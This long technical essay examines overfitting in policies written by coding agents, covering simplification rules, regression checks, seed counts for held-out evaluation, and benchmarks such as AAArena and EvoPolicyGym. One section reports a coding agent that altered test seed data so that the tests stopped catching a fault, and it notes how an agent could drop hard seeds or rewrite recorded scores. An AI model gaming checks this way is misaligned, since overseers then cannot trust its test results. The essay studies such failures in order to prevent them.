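Under Weng's rule, the agent deletes code only if the score holds, so the clearest kind of overfitting survives. If a policy's general code catches nine of ten balls and a branch written for one seed catches the tenth, deleting that branch lowers the measured score from 1 to 0.9, and the agent puts it back. The rule favours shorter code only between programs with equal scores. A regularisation penalty would do more, because it would let the agent give up a little score for a shorter program.

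The bound suggests how large such a penalty might be. The agent could maximise the measured score minus ε, which is the score that the bound guarantees. For a program of 1,000 bits and 10,000 development seeds, ε is 0.187, and a further 100 bits raise it to 0.196. A new branch of that length would have to add about 0.009 to the mean score to justify the larger penalty. A branch that helps on only one of the 10,000 seeds adds at most 0.0001, so the agent would remove it. This method is impractical with ten seeds, because ε is then larger than any possible score and the penalty would reject almost everything.

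Weng sometimes accepted a lower score. In a small VizDoom task about collecting a medical kit at the right moment, a policy that could use information about objects reached about 1.01 over ten seeds. Weng then removed that information, leaving only the screen and the publicly available health value. The final version averaged 0.94, with one episode at 0.29. A person decided that the policy shouldn't have the object information. Under the rule in the Atari prompt, the agent would have had to restore it.

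When a deletion passes the check, its effect on the true score depends on what the code was doing. Deleting dead code, which never changes an action on any seed, leaves the true score and the gap unchanged, although the limit on the gap gets tighter. The agent may also have left in a patch for a failure that a later edit fixed too. If the patch never runs on the development seeds but misfires on some of the others, deleting it raises the true score. This is the most plausible way for simplification to reduce overfitting.

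Code that never runs on the development seeds may also be a needed safeguard. Suppose a branch matters in 5% of episodes. The chance that it matters in none of ten seeds is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the agent can then delete it without changing the measured score. The true score falls, so the gap between the two scores grows, even though the program is shorter and its theoretical limit improves. With 60 seeds, the chance of missing the branch is about 5%. An agent can reduce the risk by counting how often each branch runs before deciding what to delete. If a branch never runs, the seeds provide no evidence about whether it is needed.

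Noise can also make a harmful deletion look harmless. For the VizDoom program, the difference between two ten-seed means has a standard error of 41 points if the versions run on separate seeds. A deletion that lowers the expected score by 20 points would then appear harmless about 31% of the time. If the agent tried ten such deletions, each tested separately against the original, about three would pass, so the search for shorter code would also select lucky scores.

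The opposite error is also likely, because the prompt asks for simplification right after a new best score, when the score is most likely to include some luck. An edit that slightly changes the policy's actions may lose that luck, so a harmless or even useful edit will often score below the record. In an Atari game without random repeats, an edit that changes no actions gives exactly the same score on the same seed. The check is therefore most reliable for dead code, whose removal has no effect on the gap.

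### Evidence from evolved programs

Researchers in genetic programming, which evolves programs by random variation and selection, have studied code growth, or "bloat", for decades. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) describes how evolved programs tend to become large and redundant without a matching improvement on the task, and do not always perform better on unseen data. This growth may be linked to overfitting. *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) sets out the view that complex solutions are more likely to contain details specific to the training data.

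Code growth and overfitting are only loosely linked. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, treat bloat and overfitting as separate issues that both affect generalisation. *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming* (2015) cites work in which overfitting occurred even in a system without bloat. Stopping code growth is therefore not enough to prevent overfitting, at least in evolved programs.

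Simplification in this field began, like Weng's, as a way to spare users from interpreting and maintaining oversized programs (Spector and Helmuth, 2014, *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber*). While using the method, Helmuth and others noticed that some programs that had failed on unseen data passed after simplification, and they designed an experiment to measure how often this happens.

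*Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues, 2017) tested simplification on about 900 evolved programs for 24 introductory programming exercises. The programs were in Push, a language in which deleting any instruction leaves a valid program. All of them passed every training case, but only 65% also passed every unseen test. The simplification procedure removed or disabled a few random pieces of a program, reran all the training cases, and kept the change only if the error on each case was unchanged. Each program went through 500 trials of 10,000 attempts each, with 100 trials for each of five variants of the procedure.

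Most programs shrank to half their size or less, and the share that passed the unseen tests rose from 65% to 76%. Simplified versions passed in 34% of cases where the original program had failed, and failed in only 1.3% of cases where the original had passed. The choice between the five variants made no significant difference to generalisation. These percentages are based on about 900 programs, not 450,000 independent trials, but the gap between the repair and breakage rates is large.

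The deletions could improve generalisation because they had to preserve a program's behaviour only on the training cases. Helmuth and colleagues note that algebraic simplification, which replaces an expression with an equivalent one, cannot change any output and so cannot affect generalisation. The improvement came from removing code that did nothing on the training cases but did harm elsewhere, much like the leftover patch in a game policy. Deletions could also remove code that a program needed, if no training case revealed the need. One of six programs for an exercise called Double Letters had passed all its tests, but under one variant only 37 of its 100 simplified versions still did.

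Helmuth and colleagues also found that programs which ended up small were much more likely to have been repaired. They describe this as a correlation, "if not causation". Part of the correlation may come from the exercises. Those with the worst generalisation were also among those whose programs stayed large, and a hard exercise could cause both. Of the five variants, the one that produced the smallest programs had the worst average rank for generalisation, although it did not differ significantly from the others. Helmuth and colleagues suspect that its programs were smaller largely because it could also delete unneeded parentheses.

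Simplification will probably help a coding agent's policy less than it helps Push programs, for several reasons. Random variation leaves instructions in a Push program that never had a purpose, so deleting them rarely does damage. An agent usually adds a branch to handle something it has seen, so more of its unused code may be worth keeping. The Push experiment also required identical results on every training case, which is stricter than requiring that the total score not fall. Finally, each Push exercise has a correct answer, so a program either generalises or doesn't, while a game policy can lose a few points on every new seed without anyone noticing.

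No published study appears to have measured the held-out scores of policies written by a coding agent both before and after simplification. Garnier and colleagues simplify their controllers by removing parts one at a time, then test the simplified versions on held-out seeds. However, their main results do not include held-out scores for the same controllers before simplification, so the effect of simplification on those scores remains unknown.

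*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* scores selected intermediate versions of each policy on held-out seeds, as well as the final one. The same design could be used to test whether simplification helps, by marking the edits that only simplify and comparing the versions before and after each one. For a game as noisy as the VizDoom battle, reducing the standard error of one such difference to 5 points would take about 700 held-out seeds per version, if the two versions' scores are uncorrelated. Fewer seeds would be enough to test only whether simplification helps on average over many edits.

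## Regression checks: keeping what already worked

An agent can re-run its old cases after every edit, not only after simplifying. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark of long-term code maintenance, defines a regression as a code change that makes a previously passing test fail. Most models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the benchmark's maintenance runs.

Agents often break their own earlier work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives coding agents a chain of requests for the same software. For every model, the most common first failure was breaking something the request had not asked it to change, which accounted for 37% to 55% of first failures. Of 1,251 places where an edit broke a protected test, 1,111 involved behaviour the agent had written for an earlier request. The agent no longer had that conversation and had never seen the tests.

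### Four kinds of check

*Learning Beyond Gradients* lists regression tests, fixed-seed replays and "golden traces" among the ways to preserve an old ability. Another way is to require a minimum score on old cases.

A *unit test* runs one part of the program on a stored input and checks the result. For Breakout, the input could be a saved screen with the ball at a known position, and the ball detector would have to return that position to within a pixel. This test would catch a change to the colour thresholds that makes the detector lose the ball in front of red bricks, but it wouldn't catch a bug that moves the paddle the wrong way.

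A *fixed-seed replay* runs the whole policy on an old seed and compares the score with the recorded one. It catches faults in how the parts work together. The commands Weng published for reproducing the results also work as replays. On seed 0, the Pong program should score 21 and the early Breakout version should score 387. The Breakout command runs the same script as the later versions but uses extreme settings to switch off their additions. For example, it sets the loop breaker to activate only after a billion steps without a point. A score other than 387 would therefore mean that an edit had changed code that all the versions share.

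*RegHarness* (2026) makes this arrangement a rule for robot-control code. The coding agent must put each fix behind a switch that is off by default. The researchers can turn it on only after the code passes its tests and a byte-for-byte comparison with the switch off.

A *stored trace* is a record of what a good version of the policy observed and which actions it chose. The check feeds the same observations to the new version and compares the actions. It catches changes in behaviour that don't affect the score, such as a paddle that now moves only at the last moment. But once the actions differ, the remaining observations come from an episode the new version would not have produced, so later mismatches may not be meaningful. Real improvements also change actions, so someone has to decide whether to record a new trace.

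A *minimum score* requires the policy to stay above a set level on old cases. It catches a loss of playing strength even when every part still passes its own test. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes similar losses in Qwen Code CLI, a coding agent with more than 300 automated tests. None of the tests measured how well the agent solved programming tasks, and releases that passed them all still made it less effective or less efficient.

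The minimum score should apply to each case as well as to the mean. Suppose an edit to the VizDoom program lowered its worst episode from 440 to 0 and raised each of the other nine by 50 points. The mean would rise by one point, even though the program would now fail on one of its ten seeds.

Exact comparisons only work if runs repeat exactly. Atari games without random repeats allow this, but *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) warns that fixing the seed does not guarantee identical robot simulations. Weng's Ant program also draws its own random numbers when it plans each step, so a replay has to reproduce those too. If small differences remain, the check needs a tolerance, and a wide one misses small losses.

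### An edit that repairs one case and breaks two

A short function from a programming course shows how an edit can pass every old test and still do damage. The function, med, should return the middle one of three numbers, n1, n2 and n3. In Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), a student's version returned nothing for some inputs. GenProg, the repair system that once "sorted" a list by emptying it, had six tests to work with, and the student's program already passed five. One of its patches removed a condition and added this rule:

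```
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

| Call | Correct answer | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| med(8, 2, 6) | 6 | nothing | 6 |
| med(6, 2, 8) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| med(8, 6, 2) | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The patched program passed all six tests. Only one of them, med(2, 0, 1), had a second number smaller than the first, and its median was the third number. The five tests that had passed before the edit were regression checks, but none covered the behaviour the edit broke. Storing med(6, 2, 8) as a test would have exposed the fault.

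### Passing old cases and playing new seeds

For a game policy, the old cases are development seeds, because the agent revised the program until it did well on them. If a finished policy succeeded on all ten of ten fresh seeds, one could conclude with 95% confidence that it succeeds on at least 74% of all seeds. Ten successes on old seeds do not support this conclusion, because the agent would have kept editing after a failure.

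A fixed-seed replay can preserve overfitting. In the published check for Weng's Montezuma program, the expected result is 400 points in 1,769 steps. If an agent replaced the stored route with rules that respond to the screen and score 300 on every seed, the new policy would be far better but would fail the check. If the check requires an exact match, a policy that reached 400 points in fewer steps would also fail.

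The same thing can happen without a stored route. Suppose an old policy succeeds on all ten development seeds because it contains special fixes for several of them, but succeeds on only 60% of fresh seeds. A new policy without those fixes succeeds on 90% of both development and fresh seeds. If the results are independent, a check that requires success on all ten development seeds will reject the better policy about 65% of the time. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which evaluates tests written by coding agents, measures both whether the tests reject incorrect patches and whether they accept correct ones. A regression check for policies should also meet both requirements. When an edit fails an old case, the agent could compare the two versions on fresh seeds before discarding the new one.

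Regression checks limit overfitting to the latest seed. An agent that studies one failure at a time may write a program that fits the newest seed but fails on earlier ones, and re-running the old seeds requires a single program to handle them all. In the ball-catching game, a program that always moves left is unlikely to pass five seeds, but one with a separate branch for each seed passes however many old seeds there are. The check therefore limits overfitting only if the program can't identify the seed it is running on.

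### What independent tests found in program repair

Smith and colleagues measured how well programs patched to pass one set of tests do on another. They collected 998 faulty student programs from six short C assignments. Each assignment had two independent sets of six to ten tests. The instructor had written one set from the specification, and a tool had generated most of the other to cover every branch of a correct solution. The repair tools GenProg and TrpAutoRepair had to patch each program to pass all the instructor's tests, including those it already passed. The researchers then ran the patched programs on the other set.

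The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the independent tests. When a program already passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were at least as likely to break independent tests as to fix them. This suggests a risk for policies late in development, when most old cases already work. Patches were better when the tools could use more of the instructor's tests, and worse when the researchers used the generated tests for repair and the instructor's tests for evaluation.

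The 75% is not directly comparable to a generalisation gap. The generated tests for med often repeat a number, while all but one of the instructor's tests use three different numbers, and this difference may explain some of the failures. Fresh seeds would be an easier test because they come from the same distribution as the development seeds.

GenProg also trims its patches, but Smith and colleagues found that this did not reduce overfitting. Helmuth and colleagues did improve their evolved programs by deleting code. The results may differ because they could delete code from anywhere in the program, while GenProg trims only its own edit.

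*Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (Le, Thung and colleagues) later found the same problem in repair tools that reason about what a program means instead of trying random edits. Language models overfit as well. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 449 reported problems in Python projects and had each model generate its own tests.

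| Stage | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the model's own test but failed the hidden tests | 21.8% | 33.0% |
| The same, after revising failed patches against the model's own test | 25.5% | 35.9% |
| Passed the hidden tests, once revealed, but broke older tests | 5.8% | 11.3% |

The last row supports using regression checks. Even when the models had the correct tests for the new behaviour, they sometimes broke the old behaviour, and only the older tests showed it.

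The rate of overfitting also depends on how an agent works. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that 17–26% of patches from SWE-agent, which chooses its own steps, passed the agent's own test but failed the real ones, compared with 4–5% for Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure. Even a public benchmark's tests can be too weak. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites work that found overfitted patches had raised reported success rates by 6.2 percentage points on average.

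The evidence better supports regression checks as an aid to maintenance. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), agents made three successive changes to the same software, and at most 24% of the sequences passed all tests at every stage. When the earlier tests still passed, however, the agents' code was as good a starting point for the next change as code by human developers. The study recommends that agents run the tests from earlier tasks before declaring a new one finished.

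### AAArena and the best version so far

The most detailed evidence about game policies comes from AAArena, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from 12 games in a Tsinghua University programming competition. The opponents are 1,920 archived programs by human contestants, 44 to 323 per game. The agent can't read their code, except for one reference program.

An agent has 128 units for small matches, uses one unit per opponent it chooses, and receives detailed replays. It also has 16 full-pool evaluations, in which its program plays against the whole archive for that game. Each evaluation returns the results against every opponent, a rank, and an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength calculated from wins and losses). The opponents' ratings never change, so a full-pool evaluation can serve as a regression check on hundreds of old cases.

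In Dorado, two players recruit heroes, mine gold and attack each other's base. The language model GLM-5.3 began at rank 41 out of 323 archived programs. Correcting how its heroes shared the mines brought it to rank 14. Concentrating upgrades on two heroes then raised it to rank 3, a gain of 148 Elo points and the largest between consecutive evaluations. Other ideas failed, including a team of four heroes and the unrestricted use of an ability called Sacrifice, which dropped it to ranks 46 and 43, both worse than its starting position. The agent then went back to its best version and reached rank 2 by allowing one hero to counterattack only after sustained enemy pressure.

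Setbacks after edits were common in GLM-5.3's runs on the 12 games. Four runs reached first place, five improved overall but lost ground after some edits, and three stalled. AAArena keeps the version with the highest rating, so a bad edit can't lower the final result.

Keeping the best version protects the overall rating but not each ability. If a new version beats 20 opponents that the old one lost to, but loses to 10 that the old one beat, its rating may rise, and it would then replace the old version. The agent can find the 10 losses in the results for individual opponents, but the rule compares only overall ratings.

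The published score is the highest rating that any evaluated version reached against the same opponents whose results guided the edits. The score therefore includes some selection bias, and no separate test remains to measure it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not measure generalization to unseen opponents". Using only known opponents is reasonable for a contest about climbing a known ladder, which is also what the human contestants were doing. Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in six of the 12 games, and no AI won the other six. These results show how well its programs do against the archive, but a newly written opponent might expose weaknesses that no archived program exploits.

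The same limit applies to an experiment with three times the budget. GLM-5.3 continued working on four games, up to a total of 48 full-pool evaluations per game. Its best score in each game could not fall. It stayed the same in two games, while the policy for Miracle moved from rank 26 to 19 and the one for AntWar2 from 9 to 6. Without unseen opponents, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better play in general and how much from a better fit to the archive.

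Organisers could find out by holding back part of the archive, for example 100 of the 323 Dorado programs, and running only the final policy against them. They should split the archive by contestant, because some people submitted several related versions and a random split would put near-copies on both sides. The gap may be small in Dorado, where a policy has to do well against hundreds of programs, but it is more of a concern in Pacman, which has 44.

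### When a growing set of cases helps

Defenders of regression checks can reply that the set of old cases need not stay small. Each new case rules out some programs that fit only the earlier ones. Smith and colleagues found that more tests led to better patches, which supports this. Two recent systems use the idea. In *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), a coding agent writes programs that help a robot recover from failures. It tests each program on a few typical failures and, if the program succeeds, on more starting states from the same group. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) generates variants of a computer task with different parameters and starting states, so the program has to read each instance's details instead of hard-coding them.

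The reply holds if the new cases differ in ways that a policy must respond to. In an Atari game where the seed changes only the starting delay, more seeds soon add nothing. The agent must also be able to use what the cases reveal. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried generating extra tests for 224 faults in Java programs. The tests changed the patches but rarely turned an incorrect patch into a correct one.

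Varied opponents alone are not enough, either. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in three games. GLM-5.3 reached higher ratings when it chose its own opponents than when it played randomly chosen ones, although random choice covers the archive more evenly. It did worst when it played only the four strongest programs, perhaps because repeated heavy defeats gave it little information it could use to improve.

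A growing set of cases can also show how well a policy handles new seeds, if someone records its first attempt at each one. A seed is no longer new once the agent has seen the result. *SCOPE* (2026), a system for robot programs, runs the current program on each new configuration before repairing it. A game-playing agent could do the same with 20 new seeds per round, then add them to the old cases. The success rate on the first run is an unbiased estimate for that version of the policy. If this rate rises from 60% to 90% over several rounds, the policy is getting better at the game, but if it stays at 60% while every old case passes, the agent is only fixing individual seeds.

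After a repair, *SCOPE* checks the program by replaying full recorded traces, but its guarantee of success is "instance-specific", meaning it covers only the configuration in question. The researchers measured success on held-out configurations separately, and the system beat the strongest competing method on both simulated benchmarks.

Re-running old cases also uses up episodes, which limits how many cases an agent can keep. Weng's Atari prompt allowed 20 million frames per run and counted every test toward that limit. If a Breakout episode lasts 27,000 frames, the limit allows about 740 episodes. An agent that replayed ten old episodes after each edit could make at most 74 edits, and would then have no episodes left for exploring new ideas.

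### When the agent changes the test data

Regression checks can miss a fault if the data they run on changes. *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Human Experts* (Wahl, 2026) describes a project in which some amounts of money were wrong although every automated test passed. Wahl had forbidden the coding agent to modify the tests without approval, and it never did. When Wahl asked it to review its history, it reported that it had changed the "seed data", the sample data (unrelated to random seeds) that determined which cases the tests covered. The new data no longer included the inputs that triggered the fault. When Wahl restored the old data, the tests failed.

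This anecdote comes from one developer, in an article arguing that software firms will always need human experts, and it doesn't show how often such things happen. The failure after the data came back supports the agent's explanation of how the fault escaped the tests, but it doesn't show why the agent changed the data. The agent may have done so for an unrelated reason.

The equivalent data for a game policy include the list of old seeds, the saved screens, the recorded scores and settings such as the episode limit. Without touching the test code, an agent could drop a difficult seed from the list, or replace a recorded score with a lower one after an edit made the policy perform worse. Whoever runs the checks can prevent this by keeping these files where the agent can't write to them and approving any changes separately.

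## Multi-seed evaluation: which seeds, how many, and who may see them

A good score on the old cases an agent collects for its regression checks is weak evidence about new seeds, no matter how many cases it collects, because they are all development seeds. Multi-seed evaluation, the third check in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, could supply better evidence, but the term covers three procedures. An agent can run every draft on several development seeds, someone can run the finished policy on held-out seeds, or a researcher can repeat the whole search from the beginning and compare the resulting policies.

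| What is repeated | What the average score estimates | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes of each draft, on development seeds | The draft's true score, plus whatever the agent gained by fitting and selecting on those seeds | Guiding the next edit |
| Episodes of the finished policy, on held-out seeds | The true score of that policy | Judging the policy |
| The whole search | The score that a search of this kind reaches on average | Comparing agents, prompts or budgets |

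Only running the finished policy on held-out seeds measures that policy without selection bias.

### What each procedure can tell

Using several development seeds gives the agent a steadier score, and a rule that happens to suit one episode is less likely to suit ten. In EvoPolicyGym, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote a program for CarRacing, a driving game whose track changes with the seed. Late in its run, it removed a small correction. The removal helped in one case but lowered scores more broadly, so it put the correction back. If it had looked only at the case that improved, it would probably have left the correction out.

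Repeating the search answers a different question, because a coding agent given the same prompt twice writes two different programs. Write τ for the standard deviation of the true scores of policies from different searches, and σ for the standard deviation of one policy's scores across seeds. If a researcher runs m searches and scores each finished policy on n held-out seeds of its own, the standard error of the overall mean is

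SE = sqrt(τ²/m + σ²/(mn)).

Suppose σ is 92, as in the VizDoom battle program, and τ is 60. Scoring one search on 1,000 seeds gives a standard error of 60 points for the average search, almost all of it from τ. Scoring three searches on ten seeds each lowers the standard error to 38 points with only 30 episodes. Comparing the quality of the policies that two language models write therefore requires more searches, while a user who wants to deploy one particular policy can ignore τ and should run all the episodes on that policy.

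Published studies often repeat the search or hold out seeds, but not both. Yang and colleagues ran each setting of their game competition three times and reported the median, but each run's score is the highest of up to 16 evaluations whose results the agent saw. Weng also ran three searches for each combination of game and input type in the Atari batch, but mentions no held-out seeds. EvoPolicyGym has held-out seeds but only one search per agent and environment.

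### How many seeds one finished policy needs

Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that nobody changes the policy after drawing n fresh seeds. For a single policy, Hoeffding's inequality then links the number of seeds to the margin of error ε and the accepted chance of error d:

n = ln(1/d) / (2ε²).

For d = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, n is 2.996/0.02, so about 150 fresh seeds are enough to say with 95% confidence that the true score is at most 0.1 below the measured one. Halving the margin to 0.05 takes about 600 seeds, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 15,000. Showing with the same confidence that the true score is within 0.1 of the measured one in either direction takes 185.

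The figure of 150 seeds applies to one policy. If someone tests 20 finished policies on the same fresh seeds and reports the best, the same guarantee requires about 300 seeds.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed within their range. If the standard deviation σ is known and the mean is roughly normally distributed, the one-sided requirement becomes (1.645σ/ε)² seeds. With σ = 0.2, that is 11 seeds instead of 150. But estimating σ from a few good episodes is risky. A policy that fails completely on 2% of seeds will show no failure in 11 episodes about 80% of the time, and the estimate of σ will then be too low.

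The inequality also needs a score range fixed in advance. Breakout scores can be divided by 864, but a running robot's score has no agreed maximum, and dividing by the best score seen so far would not make the guarantee valid. The normal approximation is the practical choice for such scores. No estimate is needed when a policy can be tested on every possible start. For example, if the seed in an Atari game changes only a starting delay of 0 to 30 steps, and every delay is equally likely, a deterministic policy's true score is its average over one run at each of the 31 delays.

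### Comparing two policies on shared seeds

Most decisions during development concern a difference, such as whether a new version beats the old one. A standard way to plan such a test is to fix two error rates. The significance level, here 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference between equally good policies. The power, here 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size δ. If the two policies run on separate seeds and their scores have the same standard deviation σ, each policy needs

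n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

episodes. With σ = 92 and δ = 30, this is about 148 each, or 296 in total.

Testers can avoid most of these episodes by pairing, which means running both policies on the same fresh seeds and analysing only the score difference on each seed. This cancels the difficulty that a seed poses for both policies. If the two policies' scores have correlation ρ, the required number of shared seeds is the number above multiplied by 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.8, it falls from 148 to about 30, or 60 episodes in total.

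| True difference in points | Separate seeds, for each policy | Shared seeds, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,329 | 266 |
| 30 | 148 | 30 |
| 50 | 54 | 11 |

The tester should add two or three seeds to the smallest numbers in the table, because σ also has to be estimated from the same few scores.

An invented example with five seeds shows the calculation:

| Seed | Old version | New version | Difference |
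|---|---|---|---|
| A | 440 | 430 | −10 |
| B | 520 | 580 | +60 |
| C | 560 | 580 | +20 |
| D | 610 | 680 | +70 |
| E | 700 | 710 | +10 |
| Mean | 566 | 596 | +30 |

The scores in each column vary by about 100 points, so if a tester ignored the pairing, the standard error of the 30-point difference would be 66 points, too large for the comparison to be useful. The five paired differences vary much less, and the standard error of their mean is 15 points. The 30-point difference is still not significant at the 5% level, because with five seeds it would have to reach about 2.8 standard errors, or 42 points. A dozen more seeds would probably be enough to show whether the difference is real.

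The tester doesn't know ρ in advance but can estimate it from earlier versions on the development seeds. An estimate from ten seeds is rough, so the tester should plan for a lower value. If ρ turns out to be 0.3, the 30-point comparison needs 104 shared seeds instead of 30. Even if ρ is zero, sharing seeds does almost no harm.

Pairing reduces noise but doesn't remove selection bias. If an agent tuned the old version on the shared seeds and developed the new one on other seeds, the comparison favours the old version on every shared seed. To prevent this, the tester must draw the shared seeds after both policies are finished.

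### When the mean hides a failure

The mean score on the medical-kit task in Weng's post hides how the program fails. Without the one episode at 0.29, the final program's mean rises from 0.94 to 1.02, so the program seems to do the task almost perfectly on most seeds and badly on a few. A program that scored about 0.94 every time would have the same mean but need different repairs.

If a policy's points add up over many games, the mean is the right measure. The report should also include the worst results if one bad episode can do lasting damage, as when a robot falls, or if the scores form two separate groups.

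The minimum score is easy to misread, because a policy tested on 100 seeds will usually have a lower minimum than an equally good one tested on ten. Ten seeds are also too few to estimate the rate of rare failures well. If one episode in ten fails, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from under 1% to about 45%.

A low quantile is easier to compare between tests of different sizes than the lowest score is. The 5th percentile is the score that a policy falls below on 5% of seeds. With 59 fresh seeds, there is a 95% chance that at least one score falls among the worst 5%, so the lowest of the 59 scores is a lower limit for the 5th percentile with 95% confidence. With 150 seeds, the third-lowest score can be used as a less extreme limit, with about 98% confidence. Someone who has already run 150 episodes to estimate the mean can get this limit without running more.

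### Weng's five and ten seeds

Weng scored the HalfCheetah program on seeds 100 to 104 and got a mean of 11,836.7, a minimum of 11,735.0 and a maximum of 12,041.2. The post doesn't list all five scores, but these three numbers put the standard deviation between 118 and 144 points. If the seeds were fresh and the scores roughly normal, a 95% interval for the true score extends about 150 to 180 points on either side of the mean, or at most 1.5%. The VizDoom battle program would need about 460 seeds for the same relative precision, because its scores vary far more from seed to seed.

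The post does not say which seeds Codex used during development, so it is unclear whether seeds 100 to 104 were fresh. The command sets them with the "eval-seed" option, while most of Weng's other commands start from seed 0, which suggests that someone kept the evaluation seeds separate. But Codex could still have run the same evaluation after every edit. The published files include a development log for HalfCheetah, which may list the seeds used in earlier trials.

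Selection alone would not have changed the HalfCheetah result much. If Codex had tried 100 equally good versions on these five seeds and kept the best, the mean would be about 130 to 160 points too high, or little more than 1%. Fixing failures seen in those episodes could have inflated the mean further. Still, an error of a few percent would not undermine Weng's statement that the score is in the range of common deep reinforcement learning results.

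The VizDoom battle program's results are more open to doubt, because its ten published scores may come from the seeds that the agent watched during development. The command for reproducing the scores doesn't specify any seeds, so it can't be used to check this. Ten seeds per version are also too few to guide small edits. If each version were run on different seeds, a comparison would have 80% power only for differences of at least 115 points, about a fifth of the program's mean score.

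Anyone with the code could run the program on 148 fresh seeds, which would reduce the standard error of its mean score to under 8 points. This would give a good estimate of the true score but might not reveal overfitting, because the published mean of 557 comes from only ten seeds and has a standard error of 29. If the fresh mean were 520, for example, a program that had never been fitted to the ten seeds could still show the 37-point gap by chance. Allowing for the error in both means, only a gap above about 59 points would be significant at the 5% level. Researchers who want to detect overfitting as well as correct the score therefore need many development seeds too.

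### Mazes that neural networks memorised

Researchers who train neural networks to play games met the same problem earlier. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues built a maze game for *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which the player collects objects that add points and avoids objects that subtract them. The seed fixed the layout, and the best possible score was 2.1 in every maze. They trained networks on a fixed set of seeds, while a separate process repeatedly tested the networks on other seeds and passed nothing back to training.

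The table gives the results for the simplest mazes and for convolutional networks, a type designed for images. Each score is an average over the three best agents.

| Training seeds | Score on training seeds | Score on unseen seeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

The training score was perfect in every row, so it did not show which networks could play a new maze or how types of network differed. After training on 1,000 seeds, fully connected networks, which do not assume that an object means the same thing wherever it appears, also scored 2.1 on those seeds but only 1.6 on unseen ones.

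Zhang and colleagues then made the mazes impossible to generalise from. In each training maze, they flipped the value of every object, from good to bad or the reverse, with probability one half, and kept the result fixed for that seed. A network could learn which objects were worth collecting only by memorising the maze. With 1,000 such mazes, the convolutional networks scored 2.0 in training and −0.1 on unseen seeds.

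When Zhang and colleagues ran their study, many researchers tested Atari agents by adding randomness to the training game instead of using separate levels. The study checked whether this would expose networks that had memorised their mazes, using random starting positions and sticky actions. The overfitted networks still scored high on the training mazes with either disturbance or both, and changing the strength of the sticky actions did not expose them. In these tests, a network trained on ten mazes scored almost as well as one trained on 10,000, although their scores on unseen mazes were far apart.

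Sticky actions had exposed the Brute because a stored sequence of actions cannot adjust to a delay. The maze networks took the screen as input, and a repeated action usually left the player only about a step from where it would have been. A network that has learned what to do throughout a familiar maze can continue from there. Code can do the same by saving a map of each maze and looking up the best move from the current position. Such a program is closed-loop and would pass the blank-screen and sticky-action tests, but it would have no map for a new maze.

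Training with random starts or sticky actions raised test scores a little, but neither method prevented the networks from fitting mazes with random rewards almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend separate training and test sets even for games that are already noisy.

The seed counts for trained networks don't carry over to policies written as code. The networks had to learn what walls and keys are from scratch, over around a billion training steps. After seeing only a few mazes, a coding agent can write a standard search routine that finds a route through almost any maze. It can also write a table of ten saved routes, which works only on those ten mazes. The number of development seeds needed depends on which of these the agent writes, and only tests on unseen seeds will show which it wrote.

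### Hidden validation in EvoPolicyGym

Wang and colleagues credit Weng's post as the starting point for EvoPolicyGym, which they designed so that the agent never learns anything about the seeds used to judge its work. The benchmark has 16 environments, including mazes, walking robots, robot arms and driving. In each, the agent may use 128 training episodes. It decides when to submit its policy and which numbered training cases to run. It can rerun a case, but this uses another episode, and episodes in which the program crashes also count towards the budget. A server runs the policy and returns scores, step-by-step records and sometimes video.

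When the budget runs out, the server runs every working version on 16 hidden validation cases and picks the one with the highest mean score. It then runs only that version on 32 held-out cases, and the mean score on those is the published result.

The second hidden set is necessary because choosing the version with the highest validation score biases that score upward, even if no agent ever sees it. With ten equally good versions, the winning score would be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average.

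Hiding the validation results also makes the bound for policies fixed in advance apply again, because the agent writes all its versions without any information about the 16 cases. This takes more computation. With ten working versions, the server runs 160 validation episodes and 32 held-out ones, more than the 128 that the agent had for development.

GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex had the best held-out score in nine of the 16 environments and was first or second in all of them. Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code had the best in five. Because the environments use different scoring scales, Wang and colleagues rank four agents and a random policy in each one and convert the ranks to a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.891, Claude Opus 4.7 0.750, MiniMax-M3 0.531, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.359, and the random policy 0.109.

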